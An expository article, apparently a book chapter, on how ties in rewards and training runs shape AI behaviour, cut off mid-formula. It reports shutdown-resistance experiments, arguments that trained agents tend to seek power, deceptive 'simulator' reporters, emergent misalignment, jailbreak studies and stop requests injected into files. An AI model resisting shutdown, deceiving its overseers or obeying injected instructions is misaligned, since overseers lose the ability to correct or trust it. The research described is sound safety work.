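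What demonstrations reveal about a reward depends on how the demonstrator breaks ties. If a porter always takes the left of two equally good corridors, an observer can't tell whether the right one is worse. Skalse and colleagues prove that a demonstrator who takes each optimal action at least some of the time reveals only which actions the reward makes optimal in each state. An observer who knows that the demonstrator behaves this way can rule out a constant reward if the demonstrator never takes some action, because a constant reward would make every action optimal.

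Demonstrators who make mistakes can reveal more, provided that they make costly mistakes less often. The same is true of people who compare two courses of events, which is a common way of collecting data for reward learning. In the usual model, a person prefers the first course to the second with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta G_1}}{e^{\beta G_1}+e^{\beta G_2}},$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the total rewards and $\beta$ measures how reliable the person is. With $\beta = 1$, a course that is better by one point wins 73 per cent of the time, and one that is better by two points wins 88 per cent. The frequency of mistakes therefore reveals the size of the difference. A perfect judge would choose the better course every time in both cases and reveal only the order.

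Knowing the order of outcomes is often not enough for safety. Suppose a perfect judge ranks a fast delivery above a slow one, and a slow one above a delivery that disables the alarm. This ranking doesn't determine whether a system should accept a 1 per cent chance of disabling the alarm in return for a faster delivery, because the gamble scores higher than the slow delivery under some rewards with this order and lower under others.

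Most other types of data in the analysis are good enough for finding an optimal policy in the environment where the learner collected them, but this guarantee fails when the environment changes. The hospital lift comes at once half the time, so the learner can infer at most the average reward of 10 from demonstrations. Rewards of 1,247.5 for a prompt lift and −1,227.5 for a late one therefore fit the demonstrations as well as the true rewards of 11 and 9. In a new building where the lift comes at once 90 per cent of the time, the true rewards average 10.8, while the false ones average 1,000.

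Skalse and colleagues prove that this works for any target number and for every action whose consequences have changed, so demonstrations alone can't guarantee anything about those actions. In practice, the outcome depends on which of the fitting rewards the learning method selects, and few methods would select such strange numbers. The theorem also requires rewards that depend on where an action leads, not just on the action and the current state. Noisy comparisons of short stretches of behaviour avoid this problem because they determine the reward for every step possible in the original environment, but they don't determine it for steps that become possible only later.

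### The coin at the end of the level

A trained agent can pursue the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example, in which agents were trained to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. The agents trained on 100,000 different levels for 200 million steps, and the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

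In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Running past the coin earns nothing once it has moved, so the reward does clearly rank the two goals, and they tied in training only because no training level separated them.

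When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The team also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour instead of shape. The training reward favoured neither colour nor shape, so a designer who wanted the agent to find lines would have had no warning.

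The agents' errors were consistent across random seeds, which suggests that the training method breaks ties systematically. This tie-breaking rule could also persist when the tie was no longer exact. When the team placed cheese anywhere within a small region of a maze's corner, instead of always in the same spot, the agent still tended to head for the corner until the region became fairly large.

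Varying the training levels broke the tie in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins at varying positions in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with a different method, in which the agent kept learning on levels with moved coins but received no rewards there. Each remedy required someone to realise that the coin's position mattered.

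### Honest answers and convincing answers

More varied training does not help if people can't recognise the right answer in the cases that matter. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, described this problem in 2021 and called it *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts the effects of its own actions, while people watch through a camera. A thief could fool them by putting a picture of the diamond in front of the lens.

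Suppose the system's internal calculations register the theft. Its developers want to train a *reporter*, a second component that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They reward it when its answers match those of human judges. An honest reporter would translate what the system has worked out. Another would predict what a person watching the camera would say. If the judges are right in every training case, the two reporters give the same answers and earn the same score. They differ only when something fools the judges, which is when people most need an honest answer.

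Mistakes by the judges turn this tie into an advantage for the simulator. If thieves fool the judges in 10 of 10,000 training cases, the simulator matches the judges' answers in all 10,000 cases and the honest reporter matches them in 9,990. Adding more cases like these makes the advantage larger. In CoinRun, the designers could move the coin and use a correct reward to separate the two goals. Here, the reporters give different answers only when the judges are fooled, and the judges then reward the wrong answer. Developers can still stage thefts and tell the judges what happened, but this helps only if a reporter trained on staged thefts stays honest about tricks that no person can detect.

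### Counting the goals that fit training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) apply the same idea to shutdown. Like Langosco and colleagues, they consider an agent that has learned one of several goals consistent with its training. Their argument has four steps.

Krakovna and Kramar first define the goals that training can't rule out. They represent a goal as a reward for each state, and call it *training-compatible* if it makes the trained agent's action optimal in every state the agent visited during training. In CoinRun, these goals include reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

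Next, the agent enters a new state. It can shut down, which leads to a final "off" state, or do something else. None of the states it can reach from here appeared in training, so shuffling their rewards doesn't affect whether the goal fits the training data.

The third step swaps two of those rewards. A *recurrent* state is one that the agent can return to repeatedly, such as a charging dock where the robot could stay forever. If $\gamma = 0.99$, the dock's reward counts $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ times, whereas the reward for being off counts once. Suppose the reward is 500 for being off and 1 for being at the dock. The robot shuts down, because 500 is more than the dock's total of 100. After a swap, the dock's total is 500 × 100 = 50,000 and the reward for being off is 1, so the robot stays on.

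The reverse swap often fails to turn an agent that stays on into one that shuts down. If the dock is worth 2 and the off state 1, the robot stays on, because staying on yields 200 and shutting down yields 1. After the swap, the totals are 100 and 2, so it still stays on. So every goal that favours shutdown has a counterpart that favours staying on, but some goals that favour staying on have no counterpart that favours shutdown.

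If the new state leads to $n$ recurrent states that count more than once, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ different counterparts. At least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals therefore favour staying on, which is 90 per cent when $n$ is nine. Krakovna and Kramar turn this share into a probability by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any compatible goal.

Turner and colleagues counted shuffled versions of every reward function, whether or not training could have produced it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the counting to agents that don't maximise exactly, as long as changing their goals can redirect their choices. Krakovna and Kramar extend this work by applying the 2022 result to the goals that remain after training.

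The proof has a gap when shutting down and staying on are equally valued. If every state the agent can reach has a reward of zero, both options are worth zero, and swapping the rewards changes nothing. An agent whose tie-breaking rule favours shutdown would then shut down. For example, a robot that had learned to value only parcels would face this tie in a building with no parcels. The theorem therefore requires either a positive reward in some state the agent can reach or a tie-breaking rule that doesn't favour shutdown.

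The argument also assumes that no reward is negative. If the off state is worth −2 and the dock −1, shutting down loses 2 points and staying on loses 100, so the robot shuts down. If the two values are swapped, shutting down loses 1 point and staying on loses 200, so the robot still shuts down. Krakovna and Kramar would like later work to relax several assumptions, including this one, equal likelihood, and the complete separation between training states and new ones.

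*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that a tendency to seek power doesn't predict what an agent will do in the many situations where no relevant measure of power ranks its options. This limit applies to results about power-seeking in general, but the paper argues that they are more predictive when an agent has a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

### Whether learned concepts carry over

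Thorstad rejects the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. Suppose you come across somebody's unattended albino snake for the first time. You could walk away, steal the snake or use it to frighten children. The number of bad options hardly affects the chance that you'll walk away, because you already know that stealing is wrong. Thorstad argues that trained models also learn general concepts such as theft, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests may honour them in new situations.

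The size of this effect matters. Suppose training is $k$ times as likely to produce a goal that favours shutdown as it is to produce any one of that goal's counterparts. The counting argument then guarantees only that the chance of staying on is at least

$$\frac{n}{n+k}.$$

With nine recurrent states, this is 90 per cent when $k = 1$, 50 per cent when $k = 9$ and 1 per cent when $k = 891$. Thorstad's objection succeeds if learned concepts make $k$ large, and the theorem does not rule that out.

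Current evidence supports Thorstad's view of ordinary shutdown requests. Biyani and colleagues found that when models could verify a request, they failed to comply in only a few per cent of cases, whereas equal likelihood would suggest a majority. But language models have probably seen many instructions to stop, so these requests are not the completely new states that the theorem describes. Thorstad accepts that it may be worth giving models more experience of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks during training.

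CoinRun is also evidence against equal likelihood, since the agents consistently learned to go right instead of splitting evenly between the compatible goals. It gives less support to Thorstad's optimism, because the bias favoured the wrong goal: the concept the agents carried over to new levels was "right" instead of "coin". Learned concepts can make an agent's behaviour in new situations more predictable without making it safe. Krakovna and Kramar's probability is therefore not a credible estimate for current models, but their construction still shows that good behaviour in training does not guarantee that an agent will shut down in a new situation.

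### Unclear instructions to shut down

Some apparent resistance to shutdown has a simpler explanation. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. The models had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, they learned that running the command again would start a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

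The models had instructions to solve the problems and a warning about shutdown, but nothing told them which took priority. When the prompt asked them to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when the prompt added that they should comply even if it interfered with the task. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent once the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

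Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same type of test. It traced the resistance to a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main task, and the resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. Thorstad reports that the follow-up also eliminated resistance in three models by telling them how to shut themselves down, which only required them to keep asking for the next problem. Resistance also disappeared when the models learned that a more capable system would replace them, which is hard to reconcile with a general drive for self-preservation.

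An ambiguous instruction differs from a tie. "Finish the problems" and "allow the shutdown" can each rank the options strictly, but in opposite orders, so the model has to work out which the user wants. In a true tie, restating the objective more clearly won't help, and the designer has to add something that separates the options. A resistance rate of 95 per cent is consistent with either, because a systematic tie-breaking rule could also favour resistance that often. The effect of clearer instructions and the models' reasoning both suggest ambiguity here.

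The newer tests by Biyani and colleagues used explicit requests, and some models still misread them. When Kimi K3 was warned that it had nearly used up its budget and should stop at once, it planned to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. When the models couldn't verify requests, most of those that didn't stop raised no objection either. In 77 per cent of these cases, the model neither stopped nor formally postponed or refused the shutdown.

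Biyani and colleagues also hid stop requests in files and query results that the models read during a task. The models should have carried on, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Grok 4.6 in 15, while Fable 5 stopped once and Qwen 3.8 27B never did. Gemini and Grok had been among the models that most reliably obeyed genuine requests. A rule to stop when told doesn't specify who may give the order, so a model that follows it readily will also stop for an intruder if it can't check where the request came from.

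## Training runs that score the same and behave differently

Even with a correct reward and clear instructions, training can produce different models. D'Amour and colleagues (2022) define a *pipeline* as the full procedure for training and validating a model, and call it *underspecified* when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance. *Pipeline underspecification* therefore depends on the tests as well as the training. Adding a test that separates the models changes the pipeline, which may then reject some models it previously accepted.

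### How ties between models differ from ties between actions

If $s(f)$ is the test score of model $f$ and $s^*$ is the best score the pipeline reaches, the tied models are

$$\{f : s(f) \ge s^* - \epsilon\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a difference too small for the developer to take seriously. It is rarely zero, because a test has a limited number of questions. With 10,000 questions and a score of 84 per cent, the luck of which questions the test includes typically moves the score by about 0.37 percentage points.

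The hospital robot can take either of its routes, but a finished model does not contain the other models that training could have produced, so no agent chooses between them. The developer may have trained only one model, and every copy of it has the behavior that its training run happened to produce.

The robot's two routes are worth 10 points each under its whole objective, so measuring parcels and minutes more carefully would never break the tie. But two models with the same score are equal only on the tests the developer ran. One may be much worse at the skill the developer wanted. The CoinRun agents, for example, earned full marks while the coin stayed at the end of the level, but ran past it when it was moved.

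### Early evidence from image and language models

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of such photographs, they averaged 19.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Classifiers for eye disease also differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on images from familiar cameras.

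Another of their case studies varied the seed used to pretrain BERT, an early language model from Google. *Pretraining* is the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. The seed affected how strongly the finished models relied on gender stereotypes, for example when matching a pronoun to a person in the sentence.

The best-known example of such a tie also comes from BERT. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of a small added component. On the main test, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and pairs of copies gave the same answer to an average of 93.1 per cent of the questions.

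McCoy and colleagues then gave the copies a *stress test*, built from sentences on which common shortcuts fail. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies only on which words appear will predict that it does. The copies' accuracy on swaps like this ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, while guessing would score 50. They were reasonably consistent on the other five of the test's six main categories. The large differences came where a shortcut gave a different answer from a correct reading of the grammar, and ordinary training text seldom contains such cases.

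McCoy and colleagues suggested that training has many solutions that are equally easy to reach, and later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the copies that used grammar and the copies that used the shortcut lie in separate basins of the *loss landscape*, which is the training error plotted against all the model's parameters. The basins are like valleys of about the same depth with a ridge between them, so once a run has entered one, small further adjustments will not move it into the other.

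Picking the run with the best ordinary score does little to resolve a tie like this. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs of the smaller version of BERT on a different language task. The 15 per cent of runs that did best on one set of questions beat the average by only 0.09 percentage points on another. Scores on the second set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the paper estimates that this would fall to 0.21 points with an unlimited supply of similar questions, so the top runs had mostly been lucky with the questions. For the larger BERT, the estimate is 2.08 points, so its runs also differed in ordinary quality.

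### 150 models from 25 data recipes

These early models had no safety training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether two models pretrained separately on the same data would have the same weaknesses after identical safety training. A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to make a model answer a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse.

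They used 25 *data recipes*, each a different way of choosing, filtering and mixing pretraining text. For each recipe, they took three models with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on the same amount of text from different seeds. They then gave each model the same *post-training*, the later stage that teaches a model to answer as an assistant and refuse harmful requests. They made two post-trained versions of each model, using seeds that changed only the order of the examples, for a total of 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models.

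Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For every prompt, Chang and colleagues recorded the share of answers that were not refusals, and they correlated these shares between models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two models' rates rise and fall together exactly from prompt to prompt. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even a perfect copy of a model would fall short of 1. To correct for this, they divided the measured correlation $r$ by

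$$\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b},$$

where $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ measure how well each model's results agree with themselves when the answers are split into two halves. If both were 0.95, for example, a measured correlation of 0.95 would become 1.

The table gives the average correlation for each kind of pair. It also shows how often a prompt that succeeded at least nine times in ten on one model did so on the other.

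| What the two models share | Correlation | Reliable prompts that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173. Changing the recipe as well lowered it by another 0.032, less than a fifth as much. The order was the same in all 25 recipes.

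A correlation of 0.811 is still high, and the models shared most of their weaknesses. Chang and colleagues found that the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7 per cent less often on a model from another run of the same recipe. Part of this agreement has little to do with how the models were related, because nearly all of them refused the plainest requests and complied with the strongest jailbreaks. On one large group of prompts, the researchers could subtract the average strength of each jailbreak and the average difficulty of each request. This increased the difference in correlation between models from the same run and models that shared only a recipe from 0.210 to 0.525.

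The study compared all the pairs without first selecting models with equal scores on ordinary tests, so it does not establish a tie in the strict sense. But a developer who pretrains once and releases the result has treated every run of the recipe as equally acceptable, and in this study runs of the same recipe led to noticeably different weaknesses.

### How often models fail and where they fail

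The data recipe mattered much more for how often a model failed to refuse. Chang and colleagues averaged each model's rate over all the jailbreak prompts. The recipe accounted for 49 per cent of the variance in these averages, the pretraining run within a recipe for 32 per cent, and the post-training seed for 19 per cent.

This is consistent with the recipe's small effect on the correlations, because a correlation ignores the average level. If one model complied ten points more often than another on every prompt, the two would still correlate at 1. Changing the recipe can therefore raise or lower compliance overall while hardly changing how it varies from prompt to prompt.

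The 95 per cent interval for the recipe's share of the variance runs from 12 to 70 per cent, and the one for the pretraining run's share runs from 16 to 59. The recipe has the largest estimated share, but it may not be the largest source. If the estimate of 49 per cent for the recipe is right, about half the variance comes from things that a developer usually leaves to chance.

This matters to anyone who compares recipes by training one model on each. The recipes' average rates had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, and a single model's rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.44 points. Comparing one model from each of two recipes put the recipes in the wrong order 23.4 per cent of the time, judged by the averages of all six models from each. Averaging three pretraining runs per recipe cuts the typical error to $3.44/\sqrt{3}$, or 1.99 points.

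Rankings of jailbreaks were even less stable. The prompts included 91 general jailbreak patterns that can be applied to many different requests. The pattern that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67 per cent of pairs that differed in post-training seed, but in only 27 per cent of pairs that differed in pretraining seed. When one pattern led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed 2.2 per cent of the time on a second model from the same pretraining run, and 25.3 per cent of the time on a model from another run of the same recipe. A safety team that uses one model's worst weaknesses to decide what to fix in the next may therefore prioritise the wrong ones, even if the data is unchanged.

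The pattern of weaknesses was distinctive enough to identify a model's pretraining run. Chang and colleagues matched a model from each of the 75 runs to its nearest counterpart with a different post-training seed, and found the right run every time. With just fifty randomly chosen prompts, they found the right run 98 per cent of the time. For models from unfamiliar runs, they identified the recipe in only 24 of 50 cases.

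An automated judge labelled which answers were refusals, and it missed many. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 52.8 per cent, which an audit corrected to 27.8 per cent. Such errors could have made two models from the same run look more alike than they were, since these models often give nearly identical answers. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models. The correlation was higher between models that shared a run than between models that shared only a recipe, by 0.156 with the researchers' labels and 0.203 with the judge's. The effect also appeared when the team replaced the safety data used in post-training.

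### Repeating a run from the same seed

Repeating a pretraining run from the same seed can produce a model with different weaknesses. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their models twice more from its original seed, with bit-identical starting parameters and the same data in the same order. After post-training, the three versions had an average correlation of only 0.844. Models from different seeds of the same recipe correlated at 0.814, and models that shared a single pretraining run correlated at 0.985. Sharing the seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between those two figures.

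The remaining difference comes from small variations in how graphics processors carry out the same calculation. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. If each result is rounded to three significant figures, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. Processors that work in parallel do not always add in the same order, and over a long training run the discrepancies can grow until the models differ in what they refuse.

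The original run used different hardware and software from the two repeats, but this doesn't seem to explain the result. The repeats ran on the same equipment and correlated at 0.851, compared with 0.839 for the first repeat and the original. The team also trained models that shared only their starting parameters or only the order of their data. Both kinds of pair correlated at 0.822, compared with 0.823 for pairs that shared neither.

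The random seed therefore only partly determines which of several equally scoring models a training run produces. Reusing a recorded seed repeats the planned random choices, but in this experiment it did not reproduce the same model. If a run produces an unusually safe model, the developer has to keep its trained parameters, because the training recipe and seed may not be enough to produce it again.

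### Randomness in later training and in answers

Seeds also matter in later training, though less in the models of Chang and colleagues. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning made models substantially more harmful with every seed they compared, though the size of the increase depended on the seed. The training data had a larger effect. Harmfulness was much lower when the researchers replaced the human-written answers with the model's own.

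Randomness also enters when a trained model answers. Language models usually choose each word partly by chance, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how much. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds for the choice of words. Depending on the model, the verdict on the response varied between attempts for 18 to 28 per cent of the requests, for example from a refusal to a partial answer. At a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the most likely word, the verdict still varied for 5 to 12 per cent. Larsen attributes this to small hardware variations and inconsistent judging.

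Larsen's experiment did not involve retraining a model, so the changes are not evidence about ties between training runs. Repeating a question samples new words from the same model, while the random effects of training stay fixed. Testers who ask only once can confuse these two sources of variation, which is why Chang and colleagues collected 20 answers to each prompt.

Models with similar scores at one stage of training can also diverge at the next. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a partly pretrained model with 1 billion parameters and made six branches that differed only in their last 500 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of pretraining text. That was about 1 per cent of the amount the model had already been trained on. One branch was trained on ordinary web text, for example, and another on text about harmful requests and how to answer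 them safely. All six then received the same training on example answers. Afterwards, their scores for refusal, following instructions and general ability were within about one point of each other.

The next stage trained every branch in the same way to give answers that people or other models had preferred. The web-text branch's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 points. The safety-text branch's rate fell by 24.0, although that rate had started no higher. Lu and colleagues then replaced this stage with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task. Both branches learned the task equally well, reaching about 59 per cent accuracy, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web-text branch and 6.1 in the safety-text branch.

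The arithmetic reward did not depend on whether the models refused harmful requests, so it favoured neither refusing nor complying. The text the models had been trained on much earlier then affected how much of their safety training survived. Tests run before the arithmetic training did not reveal this difference between the models.

The branches were trained on different data, so this is not an effect of the random seed. The safety-text branch was not clearly safer, because it also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the branches' answers were. The advantage fell from 9.1 points when the final text was about 1 per cent of earlier training to 3.0 points at about 0.1 per cent and roughly half a point at about 0.01 per cent.

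### Misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Some of the best evidence on larger models comes from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 models with downloadable parameters, the largest with 671 billion. They fine-tuned each on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two random seeds. A judge scored the answers to unrelated prompts from 0 to 10 for alignment.

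Training on insecure code rather than secure code made two models significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three others with only one seed. The table shows how many points lower each of the five models scored after insecure code than after secure code. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
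| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Counting significant results makes the seed's influence look simpler than it is. The largest change between seeds, 1.36 points, occurred in DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the two models that Schreiber and Goldstein class as consistent. A result can also lose significance with little change in the model, and two seeds are too few to estimate a spread. Still, someone who fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B only once could have reported either no significant effect or a clear one, depending on the seed.

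The seed also affected when misalignment appeared during the 40 training steps. With one seed, Qwen3-235B showed no significant misalignment up to step 24, by which time it had learned 96.6 per cent of the coding task. With the other seed, this was true only up to step 12, when it had learned 75.1 per cent.

When several solutions score equally well, there is not always a safer one that is easy to find. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning task to steer training towards other solutions. They found no strong run that was better aligned in general and fit the training data at least as well. The misaligned behaviour may therefore be part of nearly every good solution that training can easily find, in which case chance differences between runs would not remove it.

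*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment was also highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. An overall rate can thus hide the same kind of difference that Chang and colleagues found between models from different pretraining runs.

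### Small models and frontier models

Chang and colleagues studied models with at most 1 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems have, because their comparison needs several complete pretraining runs on the same data. They cite a project that pretrained ten models of 7 billion parameters from different seeds, using about 15,000 processor-hours for each. Fine-tuning takes much less computation, but *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* notes that it still takes enough to make comparisons across seeds rare. Schreiber and Goldstein studied much larger models but varied only the fine-tuning seed.

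Larger models may vary less between training runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked how much models trained from different seeds disagreed when predicting the next token. The models first grew more alike and then diverged. Later in training, the larger models became more alike again, but the smallest never did. These predictions were on ordinary text, however, and two models can agree closely there while still differing on the rare requests that matter for safety, as McCoy's copies differed on rare sentences.

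Chang and colleagues provide little evidence on the effect of model size. On their main recipe, the correlation for sharing a run and the correlation for sharing only a recipe differed by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. The difference is smallest at 1 billion, but three sizes, all small, are not enough to establish a trend.

Developers of leading models also post-train differently, relying heavily on reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues left out the reinforcement learning stages of the procedure they followed because those stages add no safety data. More reinforcement learning might overwrite the differences between pretraining runs. It might also enlarge them, since in the experiments of Lu and colleagues, later training made models that had scored alike diverge.

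## What settles a tie in practice

A shopper facing a row of identical soup cans has a reason to take one, but no reason to prefer any particular can. In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished *choosing*, or deciding on the basis of reasons, from *picking*, which people do when they are indifferent between the options. Picking still has causes, and the shopper may take a can because it is nearest. In an AI system, the cause may be the order of a list, a rounding error, a random draw or a tendency left over from training.

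### List order and rounding

A program that looks for the highest value usually checks the options one at a time and keeps the best so far. If it replaces that option only when it finds a higher value, it picks the first of several tied options. If it also replaces the option when the values are equal, it picks the last. Python's built-in `max` function returns the first. So a programmer who never thought about ties has still supplied a rule for breaking them, as with the hospital robot's alphabetical list.

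Rounding can break a tie before the list order matters. Suppose two routes consist of the same three corridors in opposite orders, and the corridors take 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 minutes. In standard computer arithmetic, adding the times in that order gives 0.6000000000000001, and adding them in reverse gives 0.6. A robot that looks for the shortest time will always take the second route. If the software subtracts each total from 12 to get a reward, both results round to 11.4 and the list order breaks the tie. Programmers often treat values as equal if they differ by less than a small tolerance, which keeps rounding errors from affecting the choice but means that it depends on the list order again.

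### Random draws and entropy bonuses

A language model scores every possible next token and then draws a token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. The probability of drawing token $i$ is proportional to $\exp(u_i/\tau)$, where $u_i$ is its score and $\tau$ is the temperature. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this is equivalent to adding random noise, scaled by the temperature, to each score and choosing the token with the highest total.

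Suppose two tokens have scores that differ by 0.1 and the other tokens have negligible probability. The model produces the higher-scoring token 52.5 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and 99.995 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.01. Lowering the temperature therefore turns a nearly random tie-breaking rule into a systematic one that follows even a small difference in scores.

A model that samples its answers at random can still favour one of two identical options. Buchanan and Foster offered twelve models a choice between two identical investment portfolios labelled A and B, at a temperature of 1. Nine scored below 0.1 out of 1 on an index of how equally a model treats the two labels. Six of the seven models with downloadable parameters tended to favour the first option. Yet every model reliably took the better portfolio when one clearly beat the other on risk and return,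 so position mattered mainly when the options were nearly equal. Buchanan and Foster consider the bias harmless for identical portfolios, since either label leads to the same investment. It would not be harmless if the options differed in a risk that the description left out.

Developers can encourage variety during training with an *entropy bonus*, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many options. If the bonus has weight $\alpha$, the best policy gives each option a probability proportional to $\exp(R/\alpha)$, where $R$ is the option's reward. Options with equal rewards therefore get equal probabilities, however many of them are unsafe. If the hospital robot's software listed nine versions of the service route and one quiet route, all with the same reward, the robot would take a service route, and cut the alarm's cable, on 90 per cent of its trips.

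Training does not always reach this even split. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) trained an agent on a grid with four equally rewarding regions. The agent ended up in the same region most of the time, even though the training included an entropy bonus.

### What gradient descent favours

*Gradient descent*, the usual procedure for training a model, changes the parameters slightly at each step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. When many parameter settings fit the training data equally well, gradient descent tends to reach some of them and not others.

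Suppose a model has to predict a score of 10 at the end of a game level, where it always sees a coin next to a wall. The coin produces a signal of 1 and the wall a signal of 3. The model multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results, so it fits the data perfectly whenever

$$w_{\text{coin}} + 3\,w_{\text{wall}} = 10.$$

The model could rely on the coin alone, with weights of 10 and 0, or on the wall alone, with weights of 0 and 3.33. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent changes the wall's weight three times as fast and ends with a weight of 1 for the coin and 3 for the wall. The model then gives a wall without a coin a score of 9, and a coin without a wall a score of 1. If the weights had started at 10 and 0, they would not have moved, because the error would already have been zero.

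Researchers often describe the solutions that gradient descent favours as "simpler", but which solution is simplest depends on the measure. The solution with weights of 1 and 3 has the smallest sum of squared weights of all the perfect fits, which is 10, compared with 100 for the coin alone and about 11 for the wall alone. It is not the simplest by number of features, because it uses two when either one would be enough.

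Some evidence suggests that training tends to favour simple solutions. Networks with enough parameters to memorise their training examples often learn patterns that also work on new ones. The CoinRun agents consistently learned to go right, which is arguably a simpler rule than finding a coin. But networks can also learn randomly assigned labels, so the preference for simplicity is at most a tendency. It is harder to explain McCoy's copies of BERT this way, because some relied on a shortcut and others on grammar, and a single preference for simplicity would have led them to agree more often. It is also hard to predict much from simplicity without choosing how to measure it before seeing which solution the training finds.

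Gradient descent can also give a model a tie-breaking rule that nobody intended. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three language models to select whichever of two products better met a customer's request. Each product carried the name of an invented shop, and one shop had the better product in 80 per cent of the training pairs. When tested on pairs of equally suitable products, the models selected that shop's product about half the time before training and 70 to 75 per cent of the time afterwards. When the shop had the better product in only 20 per cent of the training pairs, the figure after training was 24 to 29 per cent.

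### How the reference model breaks ties

Reinforcement learning of a language model usually starts from a model that can already write, called the *reference model*. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the trained model moves away from the reference model, partly to keep its text coherent. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the reference model's probability of giving answer $y$ and $\pi(y)$ is the trained model's, the training objective is

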